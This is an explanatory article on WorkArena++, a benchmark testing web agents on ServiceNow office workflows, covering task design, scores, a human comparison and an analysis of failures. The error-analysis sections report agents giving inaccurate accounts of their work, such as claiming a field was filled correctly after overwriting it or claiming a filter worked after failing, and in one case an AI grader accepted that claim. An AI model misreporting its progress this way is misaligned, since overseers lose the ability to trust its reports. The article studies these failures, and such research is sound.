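# WorkArena++: Alexandre Drouin and colleagues' test of planning and reasoning in web agents

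## What is WorkArena++, and how are its tasks built and checked?

WorkArena++ is a benchmark, a fixed set of 682 tasks for testing AI agents that do office work through a web browser. The tasks include opening an account for a new employee, scheduling changes to a company's computer systems and clearing duplicates from an expense list. Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) introduced it to find out whether language models that seemed able to plan and reason could also finish realistic work on their own. Of the five agents they tested, the best finished fewer than one task in twenty.

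Every task takes place on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use to run internal processes such as IT support, human resources, customer service and security operations. Employees use it through a website with forms, lists, charts and order pages. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), who described the benchmark's predecessor in *WorkArena*, reported that the platform had over 7,000 corporate customers in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500. They chose workplace software partly because it often puts functionality ahead of ease of use, so employees take a long time to learn it and do a lot of repetitive clicking.

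Léo Boisvert and colleagues presented WorkArena++ in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Boisvert and Megh Thakkar are equal first authors, and Alexandre Drouin and Alexandre Lacoste are equal supervisors. Drouin was also first author of the original WorkArena paper, with Maxime Gasse as an equal contributor. Drouin's staff page at ServiceNow AI Research lists the posts of Head of Frontier AI Research, adjunct professor of computer science at Laval University and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and program chair for the NeurIPS 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track. Drouin's Mila profile lists an associate industry membership, the Laval professorship and a post as research scientist at ServiceNow.

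Eight of the paper's nine authors list ServiceNow Research as an affiliation, and WorkArena++ tests agents on ServiceNow's own product. Outsiders can still inspect the test because its code is open source and relies on nothing proprietary.

### Web agents and BrowserGym

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) defines a web agent as a conversational assistant that can use a web browser as a tool. The agent's language model only reads and writes text (some models also accept images), so other software has to turn web pages into text and the model's text into clicks. BrowserGym, which Drouin and colleagues released with WorkArena, does this.

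BrowserGym shows the agent two windows, a chat and a browser. The user's instruction arrives in the chat. BrowserGym then gives the model an observation containing the chat messages, a list of open tabs, the content of the current page and any error message from the last action. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or sending the user a message. BrowserGym carries out the action in a real browser and sends back a new observation. If the action is impossible, such as clicking a search button hidden behind a drop-down menu, the run continues. The next observation includes the error message, and the agent can try something else.

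In the conference slides for *WorkArena++*, Boisvert (2024) illustrated one turn of this loop with a toy example in which the model must enter the name "Enola" into a text field and press Submit. The model's prompt contains the task, the page's code and the list of permitted actions. The correct answer is two commands, which fill element 14 with the name and click element 15. BrowserGym gives every element on the page an identifying number so that the model can specify exactly which element to act on.

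Drouin and colleagues found that the HTML of a ServiceNow page, the code from which a browser draws it, is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), even after basic cleaning. On WorkArena they therefore gave their agents the accessibility tree, a compressed text description of the page and its controls. One line might describe a link labeled "Hardware", give its identifier, and note that it is visible and clickable. BrowserGym can also supply a screenshot.

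Formally, the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, which here includes the whole company database. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ of that state and picks an action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to *s*ₜ₊₁ and returns a reward. Partial observability matters here because BrowserGym gives the agent only the current view of the page, so an agent that needs a name it read three pages ago must have kept a note of it.

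### The 33 tasks of WorkArena, and why the authors wanted harder ones

Existing tests for web agents covered shopping sites, forums and toy pages. Boisvert listed eight of them in the slides and said none was designed specifically for enterprise workflows. The first WorkArena, now called level 1 or L1, filled this gap with 33 tasks. The agent filters a list in six of them, sorts a list in six, orders an item from a catalogue in nine, fills in a form in five, reads a chart in four, uses the menus in two and searches the company's knowledge base (an internal collection of help articles) in one. Each task is a template with slots for names and numbers. Filling the slots in different ways gives 19,912 concrete versions, called task instances.

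These are atomic tasks, single operations that can be combined into longer work. Some still take many steps. Drouin and colleagues' scripted solution needed 47 browser actions on average to create a hardware record, against four to order an Apple Watch. But the instructions specify everything to be done. A form task comes with the exact value for every field, up to 26 of them, and for most tasks all the necessary information is on the page already open.

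L1 therefore measures whether an agent can operate awkward menus and date pickers, but gives little evidence about whether it can plan or remember something from one page to the next. Boisvert and colleagues called the L1 tasks "extremely simplistic and trivial for humans", although the agents of the time were still far from solving them all. Drouin and colleagues had already announced a plan in their conclusion to combine the existing tasks into realistic workflows that would also require retrieval, memory and reasoning.

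### Composing a workflow

The authors' standing example is a workflow for an IT worker who must onboard a new employee. It has five steps:

1. Navigate to the page for creating users.
2. Fill in the form that creates the account.
3. Open the service catalogue.
4. Order a laptop.
5. Fill in the form that assigns the laptop to the new user.

Each step is roughly an L1 task. Drouin and colleagues mostly reused L1 tasks and wrote some new ones, such as changing an existing database record.

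Chaining is easy because every atomic task already comes with an oracle and a validator. The oracle is a hand-written script that solves the task by driving the browser. The validator is a function that checks whether the task is complete and returns 1 or 0. The oracle for onboarding runs the oracles of the individual steps in order. The demonstration code on the package page, ServiceNow's *WorkArena*, takes only a few lines to loop over the subtasks, call the oracle for each and then get the reward from the validator.

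The framework can validate a task by checking each step, as it does for onboarding, or by querying the database once at the end to check the overall result. Validators can use the site's database and the page open in the browser, and for tasks that end in an answer they read the agent's chat messages. Neither a person nor another language model grades the work.

The reward is all or nothing. An agent that creates the account and orders the laptop but then assigns it to the wrong person scores the same as one that fails at the first step. This scoring alone makes a chain of atomic tasks harder than any single task in it. If an agent completed each atomic task 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a chain of five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

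Each oracle script also proves that its task is solvable, and if one stops working after ServiceNow changes its website, the maintainers know which task needs repair. Oracles can also produce training data. While one runs, BrowserGym records the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the script's command at each step. In the paper's example, the oracle opens the service catalogue and orders an iPad Pro. The recording pairs each page with the correct action, so a developer can train a model on thousands of such traces without paying anyone to demonstrate the work.

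Workflows are also easy to extend. To make onboarding longer, the authors add an atomic task that creates a first assignment for the new user, and they validate that step as well. A new atomic task needs four functions: one to set up the data, one to clean up afterwards, an oracle and a validator.

### Two levels, 682 tasks

Drouin and colleagues composed 341 workflows and presented each in two ways, for a total of 682 tasks. At L2, the agent receives the steps of the workflow in a chat message. At L3, the same workflow arrives as a ticket, the standard form in which ServiceNow assigns work to employees. The ticket contains the details, such as the new employee's name, but the agent has to look up the procedure in a knowledge base article. An L3 task counts as complete only once the agent has also set the ticket's state to "Closed - Complete" and saved the change.

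L2 and L3 tasks involve the same work, so a difference between an agent's scores on them can be attributed to how the instructions arrive and the extra handling of the ticket in L3.

The authors also sorted the 341 workflows into five groups by the skill each is meant to test.

The planning and problem-solving category has 66 workflows, 48 of them scheduling problems. In these, the agent must set planned start and end dates for a batch of change requests, which are proposals to modify some part of the company's IT. The changes must fit inside a given window without overlapping, and those with higher impact go first. A high-risk change takes three days, a moderate-risk one two, and a low-risk one one day. Consecutive changes can normally be at most a day apart, or an hour in the "tight" variants.

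In the 39 information retrieval workflows, the agent looks up information and then acts on it. In one, the agent reads an inventory chart, finds the item with the lowest stock and reorders it.

Data-driven decision making and reasoning is by far the largest group, with 156. Of these, 87 involve calculating a mean, median or mode from a chart, 12 concern duplicate expenses, and 57 are investment problems. In an investment problem, the agent must choose the projects that give the highest total return without exceeding a budget, which is a small case of the knapsack problem. The agent first has to collect the figures, because ServiceNow shows the costs in an amount field and the returns inside the text descriptions.

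Sophisticated memorization covers 28 workflows with clear instructions and many details to carry from page to page. It includes onboarding and offboarding. In offboarding, the agent finds a departing employee's laptop, clears the field that assigns it and deletes the employee's account. A heading in the paper's appendix gives this group 29 workflows, evidently by mistake, because the workflows in the appendix add up to 28 (26 plus 2), and the five groups total 341 only with that number.

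The last 52 workflows, which WorkArena++ classifies under contextual understanding, are impossible to complete. An instruction may call for a value in a form field that does not exist, and the correct response is to report that the task cannot be done. In some versions, the agent must also explain why by naming the missing field.

The labels record what Drouin and colleagues meant each workflow to test, but a workflow can test other skills too. At L3, for example, a scheduling problem also tests retrieval and memory, because the agent must find the rules and remember them while it works.

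### A task in full: duplicate expenses

An easy version of the expense task shows how much the two levels differ. At L2 the chat message spells out three steps:

1. Go to the "Expense Lines" module of the "Cost" application.
2. Filter the list for entries whose short description contains the tag #SERIES-0cbf9a92-4.
3. Among entries with the same short description, delete all but one.

Even here the agent has to work out how to reach the module through the menus and how to build the filter.

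At L3 the chat message reads only "Please complete the following task." A ticket is open in the browser, and it directs the agent to a knowledge-base article on managing expenses. The article defines duplicates as expense lines with the same short description and sets out an order of rules:

1. Keep the duplicates that have a link to a task, such as a change request or an incident, and delete the others.
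2. If all of them have such a link, or none has, keep the oldest.
3. If the dates are the same as well, keep the most expensive.
4. If even the amounts are equal, keep any one of them.

The three lines below are invented for illustration. They share one short description and one tag.

| Expense line | Date | Amount | Link to a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 March | $120 | none |
| B | 11 March | $90 | incident |
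| C | 18 March | $150 | none |

Only B is linked to a task, so under the first rule the agent keeps B and deletes A and C, even though B is neither the oldest line nor the most expensive. If B had no link either, the second rule would apply and the agent would keep A, the oldest. If all three lines also had the same date, the third rule would apply and the agent would keep C, the most expensive at $150. An agent that remembers the rules but applies them in the wrong order can delete a line it should have kept.

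The comparison is not difficult, but the steps around it make the L3 task hard. The agent has to recognise the ticket as its assignment, note the tag, find the article and remember four rules, because the expense page doesn't repeat them. Then it has to open the expense list, filter it, compare the lines, delete the right ones and go back to close the ticket.

### The agent curriculum

Each of the 682 tasks has thousands of possible configurations, too many to run them all. Drouin and colleagues therefore defined a standard sample, called the agent curriculum, so that everyone can score agents in the same way. The curriculum uses seeds, which are numbers that fix the output of a random generator, so the same seed always produces the same names, amounts and dates.

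Within each skill group, WorkArena++ puts workflows that require the same abilities, such as ordering an iPad and ordering a MacBook, into the same bucket. Each bucket has a weight, the number of workflows to draw from it, and each group has a set number of seeds, one for each time the draw is made. A group's number of instances is the sum of its weights times its number of seeds. The planning weights add up to 22 and there are two seeds, which gives 44 instances. Memorization has six buckets of weight one and eight seeds, which gives 48. The whole procedure uses one master seed and produces 235 instances each at L2 and L3, or 470 in all.

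| Skill group | Workflows per level | Share | Curriculum instances per level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | 19% | 44 | 19% |
| Information retrieval | 39 | 11% | 56 | 24% |
| Data-driven decision making | 156 | 46% | 55 | 23% |
| Sophisticated memorization | 28 | 8% | 48 | 20% |
| Contextual understanding (infeasible tasks) | 52 | 15% | 32 | 14% |

The sampling makes the groups much more even. Without it, data-driven tasks would make up almost half of any overall score. The drawback is that a few workflows get a lot of weight. Onboarding, for example, is the only workflow in its bucket, so it supplies eight of the 235 instances at each level, each with different details.

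WorkArena++ reserves master seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation. Developers may tune agents on the other seeds, but Drouin and colleagues would prefer that they tune on a different benchmark, which gives a better test of whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar software.

To keep runs comparable, an installer gives every copy of ServiceNow the same settings, page layouts and help articles. Each run also gets a fresh user account, which the software deletes afterwards, so an agent that rearranges the columns of a list does not affect the next task. The site's appearance still varies, because the software picks one of ten fictitious companies, such as Charlie's Cookies, at the start of each task and applies its logo and colours. The original papers directed users to free developer copies of the platform, but ServiceNow now grants access to copies for the benchmark to people who apply through Hugging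 Face, a site for sharing models and data.

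## How did the models of 2024 and human volunteers score?

Boisvert and colleagues built five agents from four language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o over the internet. They ran Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B on their own hardware, since both companies had published the models' weights. The fifth agent also used GPT-4o, but received a screenshot of each page in addition to the text. Every element's identifying number was drawn on the screenshot so that the model could match elements in the image to those it could click.

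### How the agents worked

All five agents ran in the same program. At each turn, the program sent the model a prompt with the task, BrowserGym's latest observation and the permitted actions. The prompt also included one generic example of a correctly formatted reply, but no worked ServiceNow task. Drouin and colleagues wanted to know how a general-purpose model would do on software it had no special preparation for.

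The prompt told the model to reason in writing before choosing an action (chain-of-thought prompting). In the sample reply, the model wrote that its attempt to select a year from a menu seemed to have failed and that the menu was probably dynamic, so it would click on it instead. The model could take only one action per turn. If the program could not parse a reply, it prompted the model again, up to four times. For WorkArena++, Drouin and colleagues added an action that declares a task infeasible and gives a reason, because agents otherwise had no standard way to complete the impossible tasks.

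An agent's only memory was a record of its own earlier thoughts and actions, which the program added to the prompt at every turn. The record did not include earlier pages, so the agent lost any figure it had not written into its reasoning. The authors called this mechanism "crude".

It is unclear whether the original agents had a history of their thoughts. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, who later reran the test with newer models, wrote that they used the WorkArena++ configuration "with the addition of" this history, which implies that the original agents lacked it. The WorkArena++ paper describes the history as part of its own agents. The history could matter on tasks that require an agent to carry details from page to page. On L1, where nearly all the information is on the current page, Drouin and colleagues measured 45.5% for GPT-4o without the history and 42.4% with it, a gap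 within the margin of error. They noticed that agents with the history tended to stick to early decisions, including wrong ones.

Some pages were too long for the prompt, which Drouin and colleagues capped at 40,000 tokens for GPT-4o, 32,000 for Mixtral, 15,000 for GPT-3.5 and 8,000 for Llama 3. The program cut the page text from the end until the prompt fitted, so the model might not see a button near the bottom of a long form. The researchers found little sign that a low limit hurt Llama 3 on L1. They ran a Llama 3 agent with limits of 13,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 130,000 tokens, and it scored between 14.8% and 18.2% with no trend. (The Llama 3 in the main runs could read only 8,000 tokens, so this was presumably a later version.) They warned against expecting the same on harder tasks, which need more memory and detail.

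To save money, Drouin and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps. They judged from the length of the oracle scripts that this was enough for most tasks in the curriculum. It may have been too few for onboarding, where one part of the task, creating the laptop's hardware record, took the L1 script 47 actions on average.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of task instances that each agent completed. The WebArena benchmark uses imitation shopping sites, forums and similar websites, and MiniWoB uses toy web pages that each test a simple skill.

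| Benchmark | Instances | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with screenshots | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ L3 | 235 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 235 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WorkArena L1 | 330 | 6.1 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| WebArena | 812 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| MiniWoB | 625 | 43.4 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.4 |

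At L3, the five agents made 1,175 attempts and completed none. The authors report a standard error of 0.0 for each agent, but only because the usual formula gives zero when there are no successes. If an agent's 235 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.3% at the 95% level.

The L2 percentages correspond to very few completed tasks. GPT-4o's 3.0% is seven tasks out of 235, all from the group of 48 memorization tasks. With screenshots it again completed seven memorization tasks, plus two of the 56 information retrieval tasks. Those two involved reading values off charts, and Drouin and colleagues took them as a sign that vision can help. That is plausible, since a chart is easier to read as a picture, but two extra successes could easily be chance. The standard errors on the two overall scores are 1.1 and 1.3 percentage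 points, each larger than the gap between the scores.

Memorization tasks also give the agent the least to work out. In 26 of the 28 workflows, the agent goes to a given page and does one familiar job, such as ordering an item or sorting a list. These tasks are little more than L1 tasks with some navigation first. The published scores are not broken down by job, but GPT-4o's L1 results suggest where its successes probably lay. Drouin and colleagues found that it completed 77.8% of catalogue orders, 40% of forms, 10% of list sorts and no list filters.

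No agent completed a planning task, a data-driven task or any of the 32 infeasible tasks at L2. The zero on infeasible tasks is surprising, because half of those instances require only a report that the task can't be done, with no explanation. A script that declared every L2 task impossible on its first turn should get about 16 of the 235 right, or 6.8%, compared with 3.8% for the best model.

### How big is the drop from the easier benchmarks?

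GPT-4o scored 42.7% on L1 and 3.0% on L2. Longer tasks and all-or-nothing scoring could explain much of this drop, without any special weakness in planning. If an agent completes 42.7% of single operations and its errors are independent, it will complete four in a row about 3.3% of the time (0.427⁴). This is a crude estimate, because L2 workflows vary in length and operations vary widely in difficulty. Even so, the L2 score alone doesn't show whether an agent planned badly or planned well and then failed to filter a list.

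The two scores also came from agents with different setups. The L1, WebArena and MiniWoB figures come from Drouin and colleagues' earlier experiments, which stopped each run after 15 steps and used the settings that had worked best for each model in a preliminary search. Some L1 tasks need more than 15 steps, so the L1 scores might have been higher, and the drop larger, with the 50 steps allowed on WorkArena++.

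WorkArena++ credits the MiniWoB scores in its table to the WorkArena paper, but there Drouin and colleagues report 66.1% for GPT-4o and 62.6% for Llama 3, about five points lower than in the table. The benchmarks rank in the same order with either set of figures. Llama 3 nearly matched GPT-4o on MiniWoB's toy pages, scored less than half as high on WebArena and L1, and completed no tasks on WorkArena++.

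### The human study

Because the models' scores were so low, Drouin and colleagues had to check that people, and not only an oracle script, could solve the tasks. They recruited 15 unpaid volunteers for a session at ServiceNow's Montreal office. Some were core members of the company's research team, and others were students at the University of Montreal and the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in the city. Each volunteer watched a 15-minute recorded talk and then explored the platform for 15 minutes.

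The full curriculum would have taken too long, so the authors drew up a shorter one of 98 instances from the different skill groups, half at L2 and half at L3, and gave each volunteer part of it. The volunteers used the same chat and browser windows as the agents, with a small console on top.

The human volunteers completed 46 of 49 tasks (93.9%) at each level. They failed two data-driven tasks and one memorization task at L2, and one planning, one memorization and one infeasible task at L3. Having to find the procedure in the knowledge base did not lower their success rate, although it may have slowed them down.

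The authors also tested GPT-4o on these 98 instances. They report a score of 2.1% "overall" in the text, but in their table 2.1% is the score for L2 alone, and the score for L3 is 0%. The table shows successes only in memorization at L2, at 8.3%, which corresponds to one task out of 12. GPT-4o therefore solved about one of the 98 instances, compared with 92 for the volunteers, and its overall score should be about 1%.

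In earlier studies, people scored 93.5% on MiniWoB and 78.2% on WebArena. The best of these agents trailed people by 21 points on MiniWoB, 54 on WebArena and more than 90 on WorkArena++.

### Was the comparison fair?

The volunteers had several advantages. None could plausibly explain a gap of 92 tasks to one, but together they make 93.9% a poor estimate of how well complete newcomers would do under the agents' conditions.

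The volunteers were not a random sample of office workers, and some belonged to ServiceNow's own research team. Drouin and colleagues respond that most of the volunteers knew little or nothing about the company's products and got only the short training. That is believable for researchers, since they don't run an IT help desk. Still, people from an AI research team and an engineering school are probably better than average at navigating unfamiliar software.

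Drouin and colleagues noticed that volunteers became more efficient as they learned the product, whereas an agent starts every task with no memory of the last one. To address this, the researchers presented the tasks in random order. This stops the learning effect from favouring any particular task, but the effect remains in the average.

The volunteers got a hint on L3 tasks that the models did not. Several volunteers set a ticket to "Closed - Complete" but didn't press the "Update" button that saves the change, so their tasks stayed incomplete. The organisers then told everyone that the form had to be saved, and the mistake did not happen again. The human score at L3 would presumably have been lower without this announcement. Drouin and colleagues argue that the hint can't explain the models' scores, because the models failed at the first steps of L3 tasks and never got close to saving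 a ticket. That is slightly too strong, since one trace in their appendix shows an agent that reported closing its ticket and clicking "Update". But that agent had closed the ticket wrongly and treated the task as complete, so a reminder to save would not have helped.

The volunteers could see throughout whether the current task was incomplete or solved. This is the only feedback the authors mention, and it did not show what was wrong, but it could alert a volunteer who thought the task was done to go back and look for a mistake. The agents' prompt had no such indicator, and some agents wrongly treated an unfinished task as complete and stopped. The indicator might have helped agents recover from some of these errors, but the authors did not test this.

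The volunteers also had no limit on their number of actions, while the agents had 50 steps. The paper's oracle analysis reasonably addresses this difference for most tasks, but the oracle is a script that makes no mistakes. An agent that has to explore the menus and correct its errors needs more steps.

The volunteers had a further advantage that the paper doesn't mention when it discusses the study's limitations. According to the instructions for participants, ServiceNow's *WorkArena ‐ Human Evaluation Study*, they could keep notes in a separate app, open several browser tabs, and use any tool for arithmetic, including a calculator or a Python interpreter. The agents could do arithmetic and keep notes only in their written reasoning. The volunteers' aids would have helped most with calculating a median from a chart or choosing investments under a budget. They would have helped much less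 with sorting a list or ordering a laptop, and GPT-4o failed most of those tasks too.

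## Why did the agents fail?

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the causes in execution traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, wrote and did. They read traces from GPT-4o and Llama 3, the best closed and open models in their study, and sorted the mistakes into five groups. They do not report how many traces they read or how often each mistake occurred, so their analysis shows how particular runs went wrong but not which problem caused the most failures.

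### Five kinds of error

Some agents reached the right page but misread it or acted on the wrong element, which Drouin and colleagues class as information retrieval failures. In a run that required an iPad Pro, the agent had to click the link to the hardware store, which BrowserGym had labeled a252. The "a" identified the link's frame, since ServiceNow's pages contain frames, or pages embedded in other pages. The agent dropped the letter and tried to click 252. The click failed and BrowserGym returned an error message, so the agent could try again. If the page had also contained an element 252, the agent would have clicked on something unrelated and received no warning.

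Exploration errors occur when what an agent needs is hidden. Links in the folded sub-menus of ServiceNow's main menu appear in the accessibility tree only after the agent opens the sub-menu. To reach the list of hardware assets, for example, an agent must unfold the "Asset" sub-menu or type in the menu's search box. Some agents did neither and got stuck. Forms can also hide fields by spreading them over several tabs. One agent filled in ten fields of a form but never opened the tab that contained the eleventh.

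In the hallucination group, agents invented actions or parts of the page. Some replies used the commands "check" and "uncheck", which were not on the list of permitted actions. Boisvert and colleagues suspect that the models had learned them from code for Playwright, the browser-automation library that BrowserGym uses. They also describe invented buttons, such as one that would create the required filter in a single click. Their printed example is a less clear case of hallucination, because the agent chose a sensible button, labelled "All", that really exists. Its mistake was to refer to the button by its label, in Playwright's notation, instead of by its identifier.

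Errors in understanding the goal were worst at L3, where the agent receives its assignment as a ticket. One ticket asked for a new hardware record and listed the details. The agent mistook this description for completed work, wrote that the form fields already contained the required information, and set the ticket to "Closed Complete". In an L2 run, the agent was on the page for an iPad mini case when it wrote that it needed five purple iPad minis, and it then ordered the case.

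In the last group of failures, agents misjudged the consequences of their actions. An agent creating a hardware record entered the serial number correctly, but then typed over it with the next value, "IT" for the cost centre, which belonged under another tab. It then found the right tab and moved on, writing that it had "successfully filled in" the serial number. Another agent, which had to order a loaner laptop, said it would click on a search box and then type "Hardware". The click neither changed the page nor caused an error. Instead of typing, the agent repeated the click until the run ended.

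In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case from later runs on WorkArena++. An agent failed several times to apply a filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. A second language model, which the researchers were testing as a grader, accepted this statement and marked the run as a success.

### One run from the first mistake to the last

The agent that missed a tab shows how one error leads to another. Its L2 task was to create a change request with eleven fields, and the chat message gave the value for each. The run ended like this:

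1. The agent filled in every field except "Close notes", which was under a tab called "Closure Information".
2. It did not open the tab. It typed the close notes into a field that it had already completed, and so erased the correct text.
3. On the next turn, it wrote that it had filled in "most of the required fields" and that only submission remained.
4. It clicked "Submit", which ended the run with a score of zero.

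After the second step, the agent could still have recovered by restoring the erased text from the chat message and looking for the missing field. But it never compared the form with the instructions, and it submitted the form with two wrong fields instead of one.

This pattern is common in newer agents too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely catch and correct their first mistake. In computer-use tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step, but 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks may account for part of that difference by producing more errors throughout, but a mistake can also cause the next one, as in the change-request run.

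### Was the problem planning or the interface?

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that most failures came from "mistakes in planning and reasoning, not basic UI [user interface] manipulation". They considered whether the volunteers did well because of their training. They accept that people learned to operate the forms and lists during their 15 minutes of exploration, and that agents might gain the same skill from fine-tuning (further training on examples), but they argue that lacking this skill doesn't explain most of the agents' failures. They also found that the models already knew a lot about ServiceNow, including details of its programming interfaces and how it organises data.

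The printed traces don't establish that poor planning or reasoning caused the failures. About half of the dozen examples involve a tab, a folded menu, or an identifier or command in the wrong format. In these examples, the agents were ordering an item, sorting a list or filling in a form. No example shows an agent making a mistake in scheduling, choosing investments or calculating a median, the tasks that WorkArena++ added to test planning and reasoning. At L2, the chat message even gives the agent the order of the steps.

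In the original WorkArena paper, which shares several authors with WorkArena++, Drouin and colleagues gave a different diagnosis for single operations. They wrote that the difficulty "arises primarily from the use of complex user interfaces". L2 workflows consist largely of those same operations, so they must still pose that difficulty.

Boisvert and colleagues also argue that most failures are not specific to ServiceNow. They point out that competing products such as Salesforce and SAP have lists, forms and dashboards too, and that an agent can misunderstand a goal or invent an action in any of them. This is a good reason to expect similar failures on other office software. The failures could still involve interfaces, though, because an agent that overlooks tabs in ServiceNow will probably overlook them elsewhere.

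Their claim is more convincing if "reasoning" includes checking one's work. The agent that overwrote the serial number opened the correct tab soon afterwards, so it could use tabs, but it did not notice that the field now contained the wrong value. On this reading, many of the interface errors are also reasoning errors, though the reasoning required is much simpler than that needed to solve a scheduling problem.

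Counting errors by type would help, and researchers have done so for other agents. *Agent S* (2024) analyses an agent's failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Planning errors occurred in 34.69% of the failed tasks and grounding errors in 53.06%, and one task could have both. In a grounding error, the agent reasons correctly about a visible element but fails to operate it accurately. *Agent S2* (2025) reports that the successor system made relatively few grounding errors and that planning failures had become the most common. The balance therefore depends on the agent. Interface errors can also hide planning errors, since an agent that cannot open the right list never reaches the later steps where it might plan badly.

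### Can small errors add up to these scores?

A rival explanation is that GPT-4o failed long tasks simply because it often failed short ones. If it completed each step independently 42.7% of the time, its success rate on L1, it would complete 3.3% of four-step tasks, close to the 3.0% measured on L2. It would complete 7.8% of three-step tasks and 1.4% of five-step tasks.

The match with four steps is weak evidence, because the number of steps can be chosen to fit. A better test uses the success rates that Drouin and colleagues measured for each kind of L1 task, including 60% for menu tasks. All of the agent's L2 successes were in the memorization group, where four kinds of workflow combine navigation with one of these L1 tasks. The curriculum includes eight instances of each workflow.

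| Workflow | L1 rates multiplied | Predicted success rate | Expected successes out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate and order an item | 60% × 77.8% | 46.7% | 3.7 |
| Navigate and fill in a form | 60% × 40% | 24.0% | 1.9 |
| Navigate and sort a list | 60% × 10% | 6.0% | 0.5 |
| Navigate and filter a list | 60% × 0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The predicted total is about six successes. Onboarding and offboarding, the rest of the group, would add very little because they need more steps. GPT-4o completed seven tasks. With screenshots, it also completed seven, compared with a prediction of about eight. The close agreement is partly luck, since the menu rate comes from only 20 attempts and the L1 agents had different settings and a shorter step limit. Still, GPT-4o did about as well on these workflows as you would expect from its record on single operations, so its score here can be explained without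 a separate weakness in planning.

Filtering may also account for many of the zeros. No model completed any L1 filtering task, and GPT-4o made 60 attempts. At L2, the instructions for duplicate-expense problems include building a filter, and investment problems require the agent to find all the records that share a tag. These two kinds of problem make up 40 of the 55 data-driven instances at L2. An agent that can't filter could still search through the full list, but it may never reach the comparison or the budget calculation. If it doesn't, its score of zero is poor evidence about its ability to reason with data. Llama 3 also failed every L1 menu task, which is an even more basic problem because many workflows begin with a menu.

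The calculation shows only that whatever caused the failures on single operations could also produce most of the low L2 score. None of this proves that the interface was to blame, because L1 failures can also be failures of reasoning. In one trace, an agent kept clicking a column header to sort a list, although the header's label showed that the list was already in the right order.

### Why the steps are not independent

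*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes that the simple formula assumes a constant success rate at every step and no self-correction. It finds that language models do not keep a constant rate over long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats the formula as only a baseline, because an agent may recover from an error and because dependence between steps can raise or lower the true success rate.

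GPT-4o's success rate on WorkArena++ workflows could plausibly be higher or lower than we would predict by multiplying its L1 success rate across independent steps. It could be higher if some instances are easy throughout and others are hard throughout. In the extreme case, GPT-4o would complete every step in 42.7% of workflows and no steps in the rest, so its score would be 42.7% regardless of workflow length. It could be lower because L1 tasks start from a clean page, whereas a step in a workflow starts from whatever the previous step left behind. If the agent is on the wrong page or has a false record of its progress, its chance of success at the next step falls below the L1 rate.

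In a direct test on much newer models, multiplying single-task success rates gave too low a prediction. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives agents chains of tasks that they carry out through programming interfaces instead of web pages. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since an agent could complete a chain without passing every intermediate check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The 3.3% figure is likewise best used as a null model, which is a baseline to compare results against.

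The baseline is least informative about L3. An L3 task adds at least two operations to the L2 workflow, finding the article and closing the ticket. If GPT-4o managed these at its L1 rates for knowledge-base searches (80%) and forms (40%), its 3.0% success rate on L2 would fall to about 1%. That is roughly two successes in 235 attempts, so a score of zero would be mildly unlucky. But if small slips were accumulating, runs should break down at many different points, often after some progress. Boisvert and colleagues report instead that the models failed at the initial steps. Some tried to edit locked values in the ticket, and others closed it without doing the work. Misunderstanding the assignment explains these early failures better, and they are the best evidence for the researchers' view.

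The baseline also makes no prediction for infeasible tasks, because L1 does not include any. In the form traces, when the field an agent needed was hidden, the agent put the value in a different field and carried on. Agents may well do the same when the field does not exist, which could explain why GPT-4o failed all the infeasible tasks at L2.

### Did short prompts and poor memory contribute?

The program cut long pages from the end to fit the prompt, so an agent could fail because the model never received the relevant button. To test whether this mattered, Boisvert and colleagues ran a Llama 3 agent on L1 with four prompt limits:

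| Prompt limit (tokens) | L1 success rate |
|---|---|
| 13,000 | 18.2% |
| 32,000 | 17.6% |
| 64,000 | 14.8% |
| 130,000 | 17.9% |

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the limit made no clear difference. But the experiment provides little evidence about L2 and L3, as the authors warn. Nearly all the information for an L1 task is on the current page, while in a longer workflow the agent must also remember details from earlier pages. The lowest limit tested was also well above the 8,000 tokens that Llama 3 had on WorkArena++, where the prompt had to hold both the page and the agent's record of its own thoughts. At roughly 100 tokens per turn, 50 turns would produce 5,000 tokens of history and leave little room for anything else. This was less of a problem for GPT-4o, which had a limit of 40,000.

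The record also preserved the agent's false statements. If an agent mistakenly wrote that it had filled in a field correctly, it received that statement again at every later turn. Drouin and colleagues had seen signs of this danger on L1, where adding the history of thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's score from 8.5% to 3.0%. Agents still needed some record of this kind on longer tasks. The researchers did not run WorkArena++ with a better memory, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the conference slides, Boisvert listed long-term planning and the shrinking of "huge observation spaces" as work remaining before anyone could deploy such agents.

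### Were all the failures real?

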